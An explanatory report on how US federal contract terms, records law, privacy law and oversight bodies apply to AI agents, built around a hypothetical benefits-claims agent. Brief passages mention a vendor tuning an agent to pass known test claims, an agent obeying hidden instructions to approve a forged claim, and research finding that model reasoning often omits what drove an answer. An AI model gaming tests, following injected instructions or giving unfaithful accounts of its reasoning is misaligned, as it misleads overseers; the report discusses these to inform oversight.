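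A GSA spokesperson said the agency was using the feedback to reduce duplicated compliance work, clarify definitions and make the clause more commercially workable. That describes the changes for suppliers fairly well, but it leaves open McSherry's question about what counts as ideological. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, said several parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the federal market.

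The objections that Will and the law firms report are mainly about data, ideology and the burden on suppliers. The clause included agents from the first draft, but the debate was seldom about what happens when an agent does something wrong.

### The clause and the benefits agent

Suppose the benefits agency buys its agent through GSA in November 2026, in a $2 million order. The final clause covers the purchase because the agent is an agentic system that handles government data.

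The contract terms would help a good deal if the vendor mishandled the claims. If an engineer used claimants' payslips to train a model for other customers, that would be a material violation, provided the ban on such training carried over from the earlier drafts, as OMB's policy requires. The contractor would have 72 hours to report it. When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete the agency's data and custom work, including customized model weights, indexes, backups and anything derived from them. Zava suggests asking for the format of the deletion record before signing, because a record that lists only uploaded files would omit most of this material.

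The clause also lets the agency look for mistakes by running its own automated tests on the agent as deployed, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. The hundred test claims that the agency runs each week would fall under this right. The March draft treated the government's tests and methods as government data and did not require the government to disclose them. This secrecy matters because a vendor that knew the hundred claims could tune the agent to pass them.

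Suppose the agent closes 400 valid claims because it does not recognize a new form. The agency can suspend the agent at any time, and the summaries and audit trail may show what it did. But no general term in the published accounts of the clause makes a wrong closure a violation in itself. If the contractor protected all the data, reported every change and passed every test for bias, it would have nothing to report within 72 hours.

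The agency could also recover little money under the clause. The contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after termination for cause is capped at 25% of the order, which is $500,000 here. If removing the agent and moving its work elsewhere costs $800,000, the agency would have to pay at least $300,000 itself. Reopening the 400 claims may not count as decommissioning. The agency would also first need a valid cause for termination, and the June draft required written notice and a chance for the contractor to correct the problem.

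Ordinary contract rules do not fill the gap either. The FAR's standard commercial terms have long excluded a seller's liability for consequential damages from defects in items the government has accepted, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. A claimant's missed rent payment would almost certainly be too remote for the seller to be liable. The claimants did not sign the contract and probably cannot enforce it. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let health facilities sue drug companies for charging more than the companies' agreements with the government allowed, even though the facilities were meant to get the lower prices.

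Other wrong actions fall into the same gap:

- The agent skips a damaged file, and the claimant waits for months. The vendor has lost no data and may have nothing to report.
- The agent orders 4,000 scanners instead of 40. The seller of the scanners is not a party to the AI contract, so the clause cannot settle what the agency owes.
- The agent obeys hidden instructions and approves a forged claim. A test might expose the weakness beforehand, but the clause does not assign the loss to anyone.

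If an agent emails a diagnosis to the wrong person, the error is harder to classify because it is both an action and a disclosure of data. The March draft required reasonable safeguards against accidental disclosure. The vendor would answer that the agency gave the agent access to the mailbox and instructions for using it, and that the vendor's systems leaked nothing. Without a contract term on the agent's use of email, the two sides would have to argue about whose safeguard failed.

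The clause may not apply if a contractor runs the agent in its own operations center and sells the agency drafted findings. It excludes AI that contractors use internally without delivering it to the government or giving the government access, unless the contracting officer identifies it for coverage. An official who buys claims processing as a service may not think to identify the agent. The clause's testing and suspension rights would then not cover the agent that processes claimants' papers, even though it does the same work as an agent the agency could have bought.

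The agency can deal with many of these problems in the order. It could withhold payment until the agent gets 98 of 100 whole test claims right, and require the vendor to reprocess claims at its own expense if the agent later falls below that level. A vendor will probably resist or charge more, and has some reason to, because the error rate also depends on the agency's forms and instructions.

The buyer and vendor may find it easier to agree on terms that the vendor fully controls. The vendor could warrant that the agent can act only on the claim assigned to it, that the system logs every tool use, and that the agent stops within a minute of an administrator disabling it. The order could also require the vendor to deliver the agent with its closure tool switched off and to turn it on only after the head of claims approves in writing. A caseworker who wanted to clear the backlog overnight could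 not then change the agent's job by changing a setting.

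## Federal records: what an agent's work must leave behind

The contract may entitle the benefits agency to retrieve its agent's audit trail, a timestamped log of what the agent did. The Federal Records Act largely determines whether the agency must keep that log and when it may delete it.

The Act imposes two duties. The first, set out in the National Archives' *Records Management by Federal Agencies*, requires the head of each agency to make and preserve records that adequately document the agency's decisions and essential transactions. Those records must contain the information needed to protect the legal and financial rights of the government and of people directly affected by the agency's work. The second, set out in the National Archives' *Disposal of Records*, forbids agencies to destroy federal records except by the Act's procedures. Normally, this means following a records schedule,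 which the Archivist of the United States must approve and which sets how long the agency must keep each kind of record.

An agent can put its agency in breach of the duty to create records by refusing a claim without recording the reasons, or of the duty to preserve them by deleting a record that an employee had properly filed.

### What makes something a federal record

Both duties depend on the statutory definition, which has four conditions:

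- The item is *recorded information*, in any form. Until 2014 the definition listed books, papers, maps and other "documentary materials", as the notes to the U.S. Code's *Definition of records* show. The newer wording easily covers an agent's saved notes, though probably not text that disappears when the agent finishes a step.
- A federal agency *made or received* it, under federal law or in connection with public business.
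- The agency has *preserved* it, or it is *appropriate for preservation*.
- The reason to keep it is its value as *evidence* of the agency's decisions and other activities, or the *information* it contains.

Library and museum material is excluded, and so are duplicates that an agency keeps only for convenience.

An agent is probably best understood as a method the agency uses to create information, like a scanner, so its output can meet the second condition. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2009) does define "made" as the creation of information by agency *personnel* in the course of their duties, and software is not personnel. But the same regulation covers any method of creating information, and the statute refers to the agency, not its staff.

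The third condition leaves the most room for disagreement because it largely depends on what the agency thinks it should file. But an agency that cannot clearly decide whether something is a record must treat it as one, and any determination the Archivist makes binds every agency.

### The August 2026 memorandum

On August 21, 2026, the National Archives applied this definition to AI in memorandum AC 11.2026, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026). Using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. To decide whether a prompt, an answer or a log is a record, the National Archives tells agencies to consider whether they used it in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, integrated it into their systems, controlled it, or have another business or legal reason to keep it.

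Two scenarios illustrate this. In one, an employee asks a chatbot some early questions for a white paper and leaves the audit trail on in case she wants to look back. She then changes her topic and uses none of the material, so it is probably not a record. In the other, an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform, and its security department extracts one person's log to investigate misuse. The extract is now a record, although keeping the log in the AI system had not made it one. Log entries can therefore become records months after the software wrote them, if the agency still has them.

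The memorandum gives agencies a good reason not to archive every idle question. An official cited in FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* said more than 3.4 million people across government were using AI in May 2026. The Army took a stricter line in August 2025, when it told its system owners to capture and manage records generated through AI tools, including users' prompts, as ExecutiveGov reported. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that create no records of their AI interactions effectively shield their decisions from oversight.

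Agents raise a different problem because they don't work like the five common uses of AI that the Archives lists: asking research questions, summarizing documents, drafting documents, revising documents, and summarizing or transcribing meetings. In all five, a user prompts the AI, sees the result and decides what to do with it. The benefits agent starts when a claim arrives and takes the next step itself. The Archives says it may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

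The reliance factor is better read as covering an agency's reliance on an agent's finding, whether a caseworker denies the claim because of that finding or the agent issues the denial by itself. Nothing in the factor's wording limits it to reliance by a person. If it were limited that way, it would apply to the caseworker's denial but not the agent's. It would then produce fewer records as people did less of the work, which can't be the right result under a statute meant to document decisions.

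Information held in a vendor's cloud may also fall outside the records rules. Under the memorandum, an agency has not necessarily "received" information that a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively retains, unless the agency captures it in its own system and uses it. But the Code of Federal Regulations requires agencies to ensure that contractors performing agency functions document that work, and to specify in the contract that the government owns the necessary records and that the contractor will deliver them. If a contractor's agent processes claims for an agency, the agency cannot leave the only evidence of that work on the contractor's servers and treat it as never received.

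### Records with short lives

Most records are not permanent, and agencies can destroy two categories of them quickly. The National Archives describes a *transitory* record as one the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for financial or legal obligations. The agency may destroy the record when it has no more use for it. An *intermediary* record is one the agency uses to create a later record, and the agency may destroy it once the later record exists.

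The memorandum's descriptions are looser than the schedule itself, so an agency that followed them alone might delete too much. The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) excludes from both categories anything required "to initiate, sustain, evaluate, or provide evidence of decision-making". A record also qualifies as intermediary only if its *sole* purpose is to create another record.

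### Seven traces of one claim

Suppose the benefits agent reads a payslip, checks an earnings record, finds the claimant's income too high and denies the claim under a rule that the head of claims has signed. The table lists seven things the agent might leave behind. The memorandum does not discuss agents, so the table gives reasoned interpretations of the memorandum's factors, not rulings.

| Trace | Federal record? | How long it probably has to last |
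|---|---|---|
| Plan for handling the claim | Probably, if the agent saves it and follows it | Briefly, unless it helps explain the outcome |
| Database queries | Probably, if the results affect the claim | Briefly, once the case file shows what the agent searched for and found |
| Email to the claimant | Yes | As long as the schedule for claims requires |
| Change to the case file | Yes | As long as the schedule for claims requires |
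| Written reasoning | Probably, if the agency captures it and the agent acts on it | As long as the claim file, if it is evidence of the decision |
| Stored memory | Probably, once it affects other claims | Unclear, and may need a new schedule |
| Message between two agents | Probably, if it passes on a finding | Until the case file contains everything of substance in it |

The email and the case-file change are easy to classify as records, because the email goes to a member of the public and the change becomes part of an official system. The system should keep the old wage as well as the corrected one, because otherwise the file does not document the correction.

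The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) gives to-do lists and one-time queries as possible examples of transitory records, and an agent's plan resembles a to-do list. But a query can be the only evidence of a mistake. If the agent misspells the claimant's name and finds no earnings, the case file might read "no record found", and only the query would show the misspelling. The agency should then keep the query or copy the search terms into the file.

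**Written reasoning**, the text a model produces before it acts, can resemble rough notes, which the Archives treats as non-records if their writer neither circulates them nor relies on them in a decision. But the model uses its reasoning as input for its next step. The Archives also does not treat early versions as intermediary records if they contain comments that demonstrate decision-making and those comments are missing from the final record. An agency therefore has a fairly strong case for keeping the reasoning behind a denial, but a weaker one when the agent only sends a reminder email.

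Stored memory is closer to an informal policy, because a single note about one employer's payslips may affect hundreds of claims. If the agent overwrites the note, nobody can tell which version applied to which claim. Clearing the memory every month is a sensible security measure, but an authorizing official who requires it may be ordering the destruction of records, so the agency should save a dated copy first.

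The regulation on working files covers drafts and notes made available to other *employees*, so it doesn't quite fit messages between agents. A finding that one agent passes to another still meets the reliance factor if the second agent acts on it, but nobody could sort thousands of such messages by hand. For apps such as Signal, the National Archives' *Recordkeeping Requirements for Records Created on Third-Party Messaging Applications* allows automated tools to capture all messages and manage them by category, which would suit agents too.

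### An agent tidies a folder

A manager asks an agent to clear duplicates and old drafts out of a shared folder, and it deletes 300 files overnight. Some deletions are lawful, because a duplicate kept only for convenience is not a record. But two identical files can both be records if the agency uses them differently, for example when copies of a married couple's tax return support two separate claims. An agent that compares only the files' contents cannot detect that difference in use. It may also delete a draft on which a supervisor wrote the reason for an exception.

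Even accidental destruction of a record can be unauthorized. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Unlawful or Accidental Removal, Defacing, Alteration, or Destruction of Records* (2009), destruction is unauthorized if the record has no schedule, if its retention period has not ended, or if a lawsuit or information request requires the agency to hold it. The agency must promptly report the loss to the National Archives, including the exact circumstances and any attempt to recover the files. According to the National Archives' *Unauthorized Dispositions*, the Archives opens a case file for each allegation, including those from journalists and private citizens. The penalties include fines and imprisonment, but the main criminal statute covers willful destruction, so a manager who gave a careless instruction would probably not face prosecution.

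The agency may have little time to recover deleted files. The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 3.2* (2023) lets it destroy a full backup once it has verified the second full backup made afterward. With weekly backups, the agency could destroy the last copy of a deleted file within about two weeks.

It would be safer to give the agent no power to delete. It could move files to a holding folder, which a records officer could empty after checking the files against the schedule. Some officials want agents to do more. Federal News Network's *Agencies look to AI, automation amid growth in digital records* reports that J.D. Smith, a Defense Department official, told a vendor-sponsored panel that AI agents could carry out file plans and disposition schedules. Such an agent might file more consistently than busy employees do. But if it put claim files in the wrong category, it would delete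 them in bulk on the wrong schedule, and the deletions would look properly authorized.

### A denied claimant asks why

Suppose the agency kept only the denial letter, which gives the claimant's income as the reason. The claimant thinks the figure is wrong and wants to know where it came from. The letter may satisfy the duty to give reasons, but it doesn't show which payslip the agent read, which earnings record it opened or whether it counted a bonus twice.

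The agency has probably breached its duty to document the decision. The Code of Federal Regulations defines adequate documentation as complete and accurate to the extent required, and designed to protect the rights of the people an agency affects. A claimant cannot contest a figure without knowing its source, and the case file does not contain the wage, its source or the calculation. If it did, the agency could fairly argue that the letter is the official record and everything before it was scratch work.

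The agency also cannot reliably reconstruct the decision. If it asks the agent for an explanation months later, the agent writes a new text. If it runs the claim again, the vendor may have replaced the model, and the Archives does not treat unmodified commercial software as a federal record that the agency must keep. A second run may still reveal an error, but it is not evidence of what happened in the first.

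The claimant needs only the documents the agent used, the figures it took from them with page numbers, the rule it applied, the versions of the model and instructions, and the name of any employee who reviewed the result. This would fit on a page or two.

### Security logs

Agencies also keep logs to catch intruders, under separate rules. In May 2026, OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, known as M-26-14, replaced a 2021 memorandum, M-21-31. Civilian agencies must keep their logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. For the benefits agent, the logs must show, with accurate times, which identity it used and which items it accessed, changed or destroyed. They would therefore help reveal the deleted files but would not explain the denial, because OMB does not require agencies to log why software acted.

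The National Archives and OMB set conflicting retention periods for event logs. The Archives' schedule still sets 30 months for logs required by M-21-31, which OMB has rescinded, while OMB sets a one-year minimum. OMB's minimum does not resolve the conflict, because OMB acknowledges that other records schedules still apply. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 3.2, Information Systems Security Records* (2024) also explains that only a schedule can authorize disposal. Until the Archives updates its schedule, the cautious choice is to keep the logs for 30 months.

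Another part of the schedule covers audit trails used to monitor access. For highly sensitive systems, the agency must keep these records for six years after it changes a password or closes the account. An agent whose tokens expire every ten minutes has nothing quite like a password, so the agency should count the six years from the day it closes the agent's account.

### Freedom of Information requests

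The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask for agency records. In the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), the media lawyer Steve Zansberg writes that a court first asks whether the material is an agency record, and then whether the government has shown that an exemption applies. What counts as an agency record under FOIA depends mostly on whether the agency created or obtained the material and controls it. An agent's notes could therefore be open to a request even if the Archives would let the agency throw them away.

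No court had published a decision on officials' conversations with chatbots when Zansberg wrote in September 2026. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had refused to release prompts and responses used in making policy, citing the exemption for internal deliberations. That exemption is meant to let officials speak candidly, and an agent will not become less candid because its notes may be released. But an official's prompts can reveal the official's thinking, so a court might protect a conversation with a chatbot more readily than the trace of an agent that worked alone.

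FOIA would require the benefits agency to find the agent's records, stop any automatic deletion of them once a request covers them, and remove other people's private information. It would not require the agency to create an explanation that it never recorded. The process is also too slow for someone who has 60 days to appeal a denial of benefits. Federal agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal 2025, and the Education Department took 171 days on average to process a simple one, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*.

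### The Privacy Act and data matching

The Privacy Act of 1974 protects citizens and permanent residents. Most of its duties apply to a *system of records*, a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or other identifier. The agency must publish a notice describing the system, and people can generally see their own records and ask for corrections. The claim files surely qualify. A store of agent traces qualifies if staff look them up by claimant, but probably not if they search only by date or software version.

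Courts have generally looked at how an agency retrieves information in practice, not at what its software could do. An agent could change that practice without anyone deciding to. If it started searching old traces by name to see how it had treated someone before, the agency might be running a system of records it had never announced. Engineers can prevent this by denying the agent access to the traces, or the agency can publish the notice before allowing such searches.

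The Act's matching rules may restrict the agent more than any other part of records law. They cover computerized comparisons of personal records from different sources to check eligibility for federal benefits. An agency that compares only its own records is usually exempt, but if the agent compares claims with another department's wage database, the two agencies normally need a written agreement. Before the benefits agency denies or stops payments because of a match, it must independently verify the information, tell the claimant what it found and allow time to contest it.

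An AI agent could not lawfully find a wage in the other department's data and deny the claim a minute later. The Act requires the agency to verify the information, which does not clearly rule out using software. But verification includes checking whether and when the person actually had the income, which a second look at the same database would not establish. An agency might argue that an agent's single lookups are not "matching" at all. That argument seems risky because agencies already sign matching agreements for systems that check applicants one at a time.

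### How much of the trace to keep

The simplest policy would be to save every prompt, query, message and line of reasoning. Investigators could then follow an error back to its source, and the agency would not have to guess which traces would matter. Ramzanali and Mullins's concern about oversight also supports this policy, especially for agents, because no employee remembers what happened.

The usual objection is cost. OMB abandoned its 2021 logging rules partly because keeping vast amounts of data "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. For an agent's text, though, storage may be the smaller part of the cost. An agent that handled 10,000 claims a day, with twenty steps per claim and 10 kilobytes of text per step, would produce about 500 gigabytes in 250 working days, which fits on an ordinary disk. Searching that text, redacting it for requesters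 and protecting it would cost much more than storing it.

Privacy is a better reason to keep less. A full trace copies diagnoses and payslips into a second location, where a thief or a curious employee may find them. The agency can reduce this risk by recording which page the agent read instead of copying the page.

Written reasoning also may not show what drove an action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models test questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues used questions without planted hints and found far fewer problems in the better models. They asked, for example,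 whether one thing was larger than another and then asked the reverse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet justified contradictory answers in about 0.04% of cases, compared with 13% for GPT-4o-mini, a small model. These rates may not hold for the newer models agencies now buy, but GSA's 2026 contract clause includes a similar warning about summaries of an agent's steps.

This is a reason to treat the agent's written reasoning as a lead, not as proof. If the agent wrote that no reply had arrived, an investigator can check the log of its actions to see whether it searched the right mailbox. The log is better evidence of what the agent did. To test whether the wage affected the denial, the agency could change the wage in a copy of the file and run the same model on it several times. Deleting the reasoning because it is sometimes misleading would leave the investigator with less to check.

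The benefits agency could reasonably keep the agent's actions and findings for as long as it keeps the claim file, and the full reasoning for denials and closures until the time for appeal has passed. It could delete the reasoning for routine reminders within weeks. Where no existing schedule fits, the agency would have to propose one to the Archivist, who must publish a notice and allow public comment before approving it. Until then, the agency may not destroy any trace that is an unscheduled federal record, so it should propose the schedule before the agent processes its first claim.

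## How far the rules bind in practice

If the benefits agency let its agent close claims without an impact assessment or an approved records schedule, nothing would automatically switch the agent off. Someone would have to notice the lapse, and most of the people who look for such lapses can only recommend a fix.

### Who checks, and what they can compel

| Who checks | What they can demand | Can they stop the agent? |
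|---|---|---|
| The agency's own officials | Anything the agency holds | Yes, for instance by withdrawing the authorization to operate (ATO) |
| OMB | Proof of compliance, waivers and determinations | Indirectly, through instructions and money |
| Inspectors general | Agency records, and other parties' documents by subpoena | No, they recommend changes and report to Congress |
| GAO | Agency records, if necessary by going to court | No, it recommends changes |
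| Congress | Testimony and documents by subpoena | Yes, by passing a law or denying funds |
| Courts | Evidence in a case before them | Yes, if the agency broke a law that the plaintiff can enforce |

OMB has more direct power over an agency than any other outside body. M-25-21 lets it ask for documentation of the minimum practices at any time, and the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 lets it restrict an agency's technology spending. But OMB also wrote the memorandum to speed up AI adoption, so it may be reluctant to cut off an agency for adopting too fast.

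Inspectors general work inside agencies but also report to Congress. FISMA requires a yearly independent evaluation of each agency's security program, which the inspector general normally carries out or commissions. Evaluators test only a subset of systems, so an agent with an expired ATO could go unnoticed for years if its system was never selected.

FedRAMP calls itself "not an oversight or enforcement body". It points to a March 2026 report in which the council of inspectors general described many cases where agencies failed to meet their responsibilities for cloud services.

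GAO began checking agencies' AI inventories before the current rules existed. In December 2023, it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including that 15 of them correct or complete their inventories. If an agency ignores such a recommendation, GAO will probably keep listing it publicly as open, and the agency may be questioned about it at a hearing.

### Lawful ways around the AI safeguards

The benefits agency might not need to break any rule, because M-25-21 leaves several ways to run a consequential AI system without some or all of the minimum practices.

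One way to avoid the full requirements is to call the system a pilot. The chief AI officer must certify the pilot, which must be limited in scale and duration. People should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. But OMB sets no maximum size or length, so a six-month pilot of the benefits agent could close about 5,000 claims at forty a day. A pilot also attracts less attention because OMB requires the inventory's safeguard fields only for fully deployed high-impact uses.

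The chief AI officer can also waive individual practices after finding in writing that a practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), a Federation of American Scientists analysis, calls this standard more permissive than the Biden administration's, but the earlier memorandum used nearly the same words.

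Agencies seem to prefer a third route, which is to determine that a use on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses is not high-impact. The 2025 inventory contains 110 such determinations. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow, told FedScoop that many rest on the argument that the output is not a principal basis for a decision. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made this argument for ELITE, a lead-generating tool from the data company Palantir. DHS said the tool produces only standardized address data, FedScoop reported.

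In a Brookings study, Wirtschafter matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 85% of those with the older risk labels kept a high-impact label. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement.

### Defense and intelligence agents

M-25-21 does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system. Federal law defines these systems mainly by function. They include systems used for intelligence work or for command of military forces and weapons, and systems that handle classified information. Routine administrative systems, such as those for payroll and logistics, do not qualify merely because they support a military mission.

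A Defense Department agent that decides employees' travel claims would normally fall under OMB memo M-25-21, and would have to follow the memo's minimum practices if it were high-impact. But the department does not have to inventory its individual AI uses, so outsiders have no list to check. OMB encourages intelligence agencies to follow the minimum practices but does not require them to, even for ordinary office systems.

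For the excluded systems, OMB refers agencies to the Defense Department's Responsible AI strategy, the intelligence community's AI ethics principles, and Defense Department Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The directive is the firmest of the three. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. An agent that ranks intelligence reports is not a weapon, so the directive would not cover it even if officers chose targets from its ranking.

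National security systems still need an ATO, with security controls chosen under separate government standards. Officials therefore examine access to these systems, but the public is much less likely to learn how an agent uses that access.

### What the inventories show

Agencies labeled 445 (12%) of the 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory as high-impact. In 2024, they applied the corresponding labels to 351 uses, or 16.5% of that year's inventory. The number of agents among the 445 is unknown because the inventory form has no question that identifies them.

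Agencies vary widely in how often they label a use high-impact. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of OMB's data, counts 215 high-impact uses among the 367 at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), but only 2 among the 447 at the Department of Health and Human Services, which runs Medicare. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) says that agencies apply the label inconsistently and typically describe a use in a single sentence. It is therefore hard to tell whether the health department's figure reflects safer uses or a narrower reading of the definition.

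Counts also differ because sources count different things. Government Executive (2026) describes all 447 uses on the health department's list as active, but inventories also include planned and retired uses. Brookings notes that the inventories leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting initiative. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), GAO counted 126 active uses in June 2025, but 65 of them were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research. The public list could therefore show less than half of the IRS's active uses.

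An annual list can also become outdated quickly. The FBI disclosed 50 AI uses in January 2026. By August it had 139 approved uses, according to its chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, in FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). A spokesperson said the additional approvals would appear in the next annual inventory, which is all the reporting rules require.

The safeguard fields were mostly incomplete when OMB published the inventory in April. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information. In the independent tally, 16 of the 445 high-impact uses had an established appeal process, 78 had one in progress, 34 were marked not applicable and 317 were blank. Brookings' figure is the better measure of compliance because the tally includes pilots and planned uses, whose safeguard fields agencies could leave blank.

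### After the April 2026 deadline

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and compared their inventories with earlier versions to find out how they had met the April 3 deadline for the minimum practices (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The table gives the main results from that month.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
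| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but listed monitoring as in progress and had no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot, and gave no appeal process for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabeled a records system as not high-impact, and had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
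| Energy | Relabeled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no updated inventory |

The two uses that Energy relabeled were Microsoft products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. One of them, Copilot Studio, is a tool for building agents. Relabeling it is defensible, since the tool makes no decisions until someone builds an agent with it. But Energy then needs to classify each agent that staff build, and a single inventory entry for Copilot Studio would not show whether Energy had done so.

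The Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. The waiver excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the department had labeled the tool not high-impact and so did not need a waiver.

DHS posted its update in July, with most of the safeguard fields filled in. The Justice Department still had not posted one in August. According to its January inventory, the FBI had completed none of the requirements for its nine deployed high-impact uses. Noyes said a review board tests every use, so the FBI may have done more than it has published. But OMB told agencies to update their inventories to reflect compliance with the deadline, and Justice was late in doing so.

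### What auditors found

Audits go further than inventories because auditors can ask for the documents behind an agency's answers. In September 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration examined how the IRS checks the data in its high-impact AI. The auditors interviewed program managers and data scientists and reviewed the records for five cases. Four of the five had no testing documentation, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026).

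IRS managers said they had completed the data checks, and the auditors did not conclude that the data was bad. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate for the IRS, let alone for the whole government. Still, an undocumented test of an agent is nearly useless, because nobody can rerun it and compare the results when the vendor replaces the model.

The same audit found that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks in some cases (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*). The IRS agreed with the recommendations and said it would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline.

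An earlier inspector general audit examined the IRS's chatbots. Bramwell (2026), in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*, reports that the performance data was too unreliable for the IRS to tell whether the chatbots worked. Without reliable data, an agency cannot do the ongoing monitoring that M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI, even if its staff are willing.

The Small Business Administration's (SBA's) inspector general called for an AI governance board, a generative AI strategy and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). OMB had told large agencies, including SBA, to convene a governance board by July 2025. SBA had also reported no high-impact uses. That is possible but surprising, because SBA's main business is loans and OMB presumes that using AI in decisions on federal loan requests is high-impact.

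These findings cover documentation, classification and performance, but they do not give a rate of expired or missing ATOs for AI systems. Agencies report in the inventory whether each use has an ATO, but those answers are self-reported. The inventory also lists only the uses an agency knows about, so it cannot show whether employees are using AI tools the agency never approved.

### Two tools in immigration enforcement

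In September 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, began using a tool that captures and analyzes license plates. ICE labeled the tool high-impact, and OMB's list of such uses expressly includes tracking private vehicles over time in public spaces. In January, ICE described every safeguard as "in progress", which left it until April 3 to finish them or stop using the tool.

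The July update did neither, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). ICE relabeled the tool a pilot, gave no reason and deleted the answers about safeguards. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment before publication.

The new label would be lawful if the chief AI officer had certified a pilot of limited scale and duration, but the inventory does not show whether that happened. Calling a tool a pilot after listing it as deployed is also odd, and drivers have little means of opting out of a camera. No outside body is known to have intervened. Reporters discovered the change by comparing the new inventory with the earlier version, which DHS had published. FedScoop does not identify anyone harmed by the tool, but without published monitoring results, a driver whom ICE stopped because of a misread plate would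 have trouble showing that the tool was at fault.

ICE had also been using a real-time translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025. Translation that directly informs an agency decision is another presumed high-impact use. A wrongly translated date could make a truthful person seem to contradict their own application. But in January 2026 the inventory still listed the tool as not deployed, so ICE did not have to answer the questions about safeguards.

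ICE corrected this in July. Tom Bowman, a policy counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology, praised the new entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the steps ICE takes to reduce them. He also pointed out that the tool had been in use for a year before the public inventory showed this. The inventory rule failed here because it relies on the agency to report a tool's status correctly.

Bowman considered another change in the July update the most troubling. Customs and Border Protection had reported safeguards for a mobile identity tool for travelers, then decided the tool was not high-impact and erased its answers about safeguards without explanation. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary and justification for each such determination, as far as the law allows. Unless the justification appears elsewhere, the agency did not follow that rule.

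Some risky tools were retired, including ICE's "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely noncitizens were to evade the authorities while their cases were pending. Wirtschafter guessed that the tool had not helped as ICE intended. The deadline may also have contributed, because ICE would have had to document the tool's safeguards to keep using it.

### Why agencies fall short

Similar uses may get different labels partly because the rules do not fit the technology. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision, because people usually combine AI with their own judgment. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

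It does not explain blank fields for tools that an agency itself labeled high-impact. If a practice were unworkable for one of those tools, the chief AI officer could have waived it, but agencies have rarely used waivers.

A shortage of staff also helps explain how far the rules bind in practice. Brookings found that just under 3% of about 56,000 federal listings for technical jobs since 2016 mentioned AI skills. Since the start of 2025, agencies have posted only 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise. Langevin notes that some chief AI officers also have unrelated duties and little support. The small agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., was still working out how to handle waivers. GAO warned that staff cuts and the lack of a plan to fill skills gaps made AI projects at the IRS more likely to fail, according to Accounting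 Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts*.

Staffing is a weaker excuse for the largest agencies. VA filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses by April, while Justice had published nothing new on the FBI's nine uses by August. DHS lost time to a government shutdown, which had lasted more than 50 days when FedScoop checked in April. But agencies had a year's notice, and many of the practices date from the Biden administration's March 2024 memorandum.

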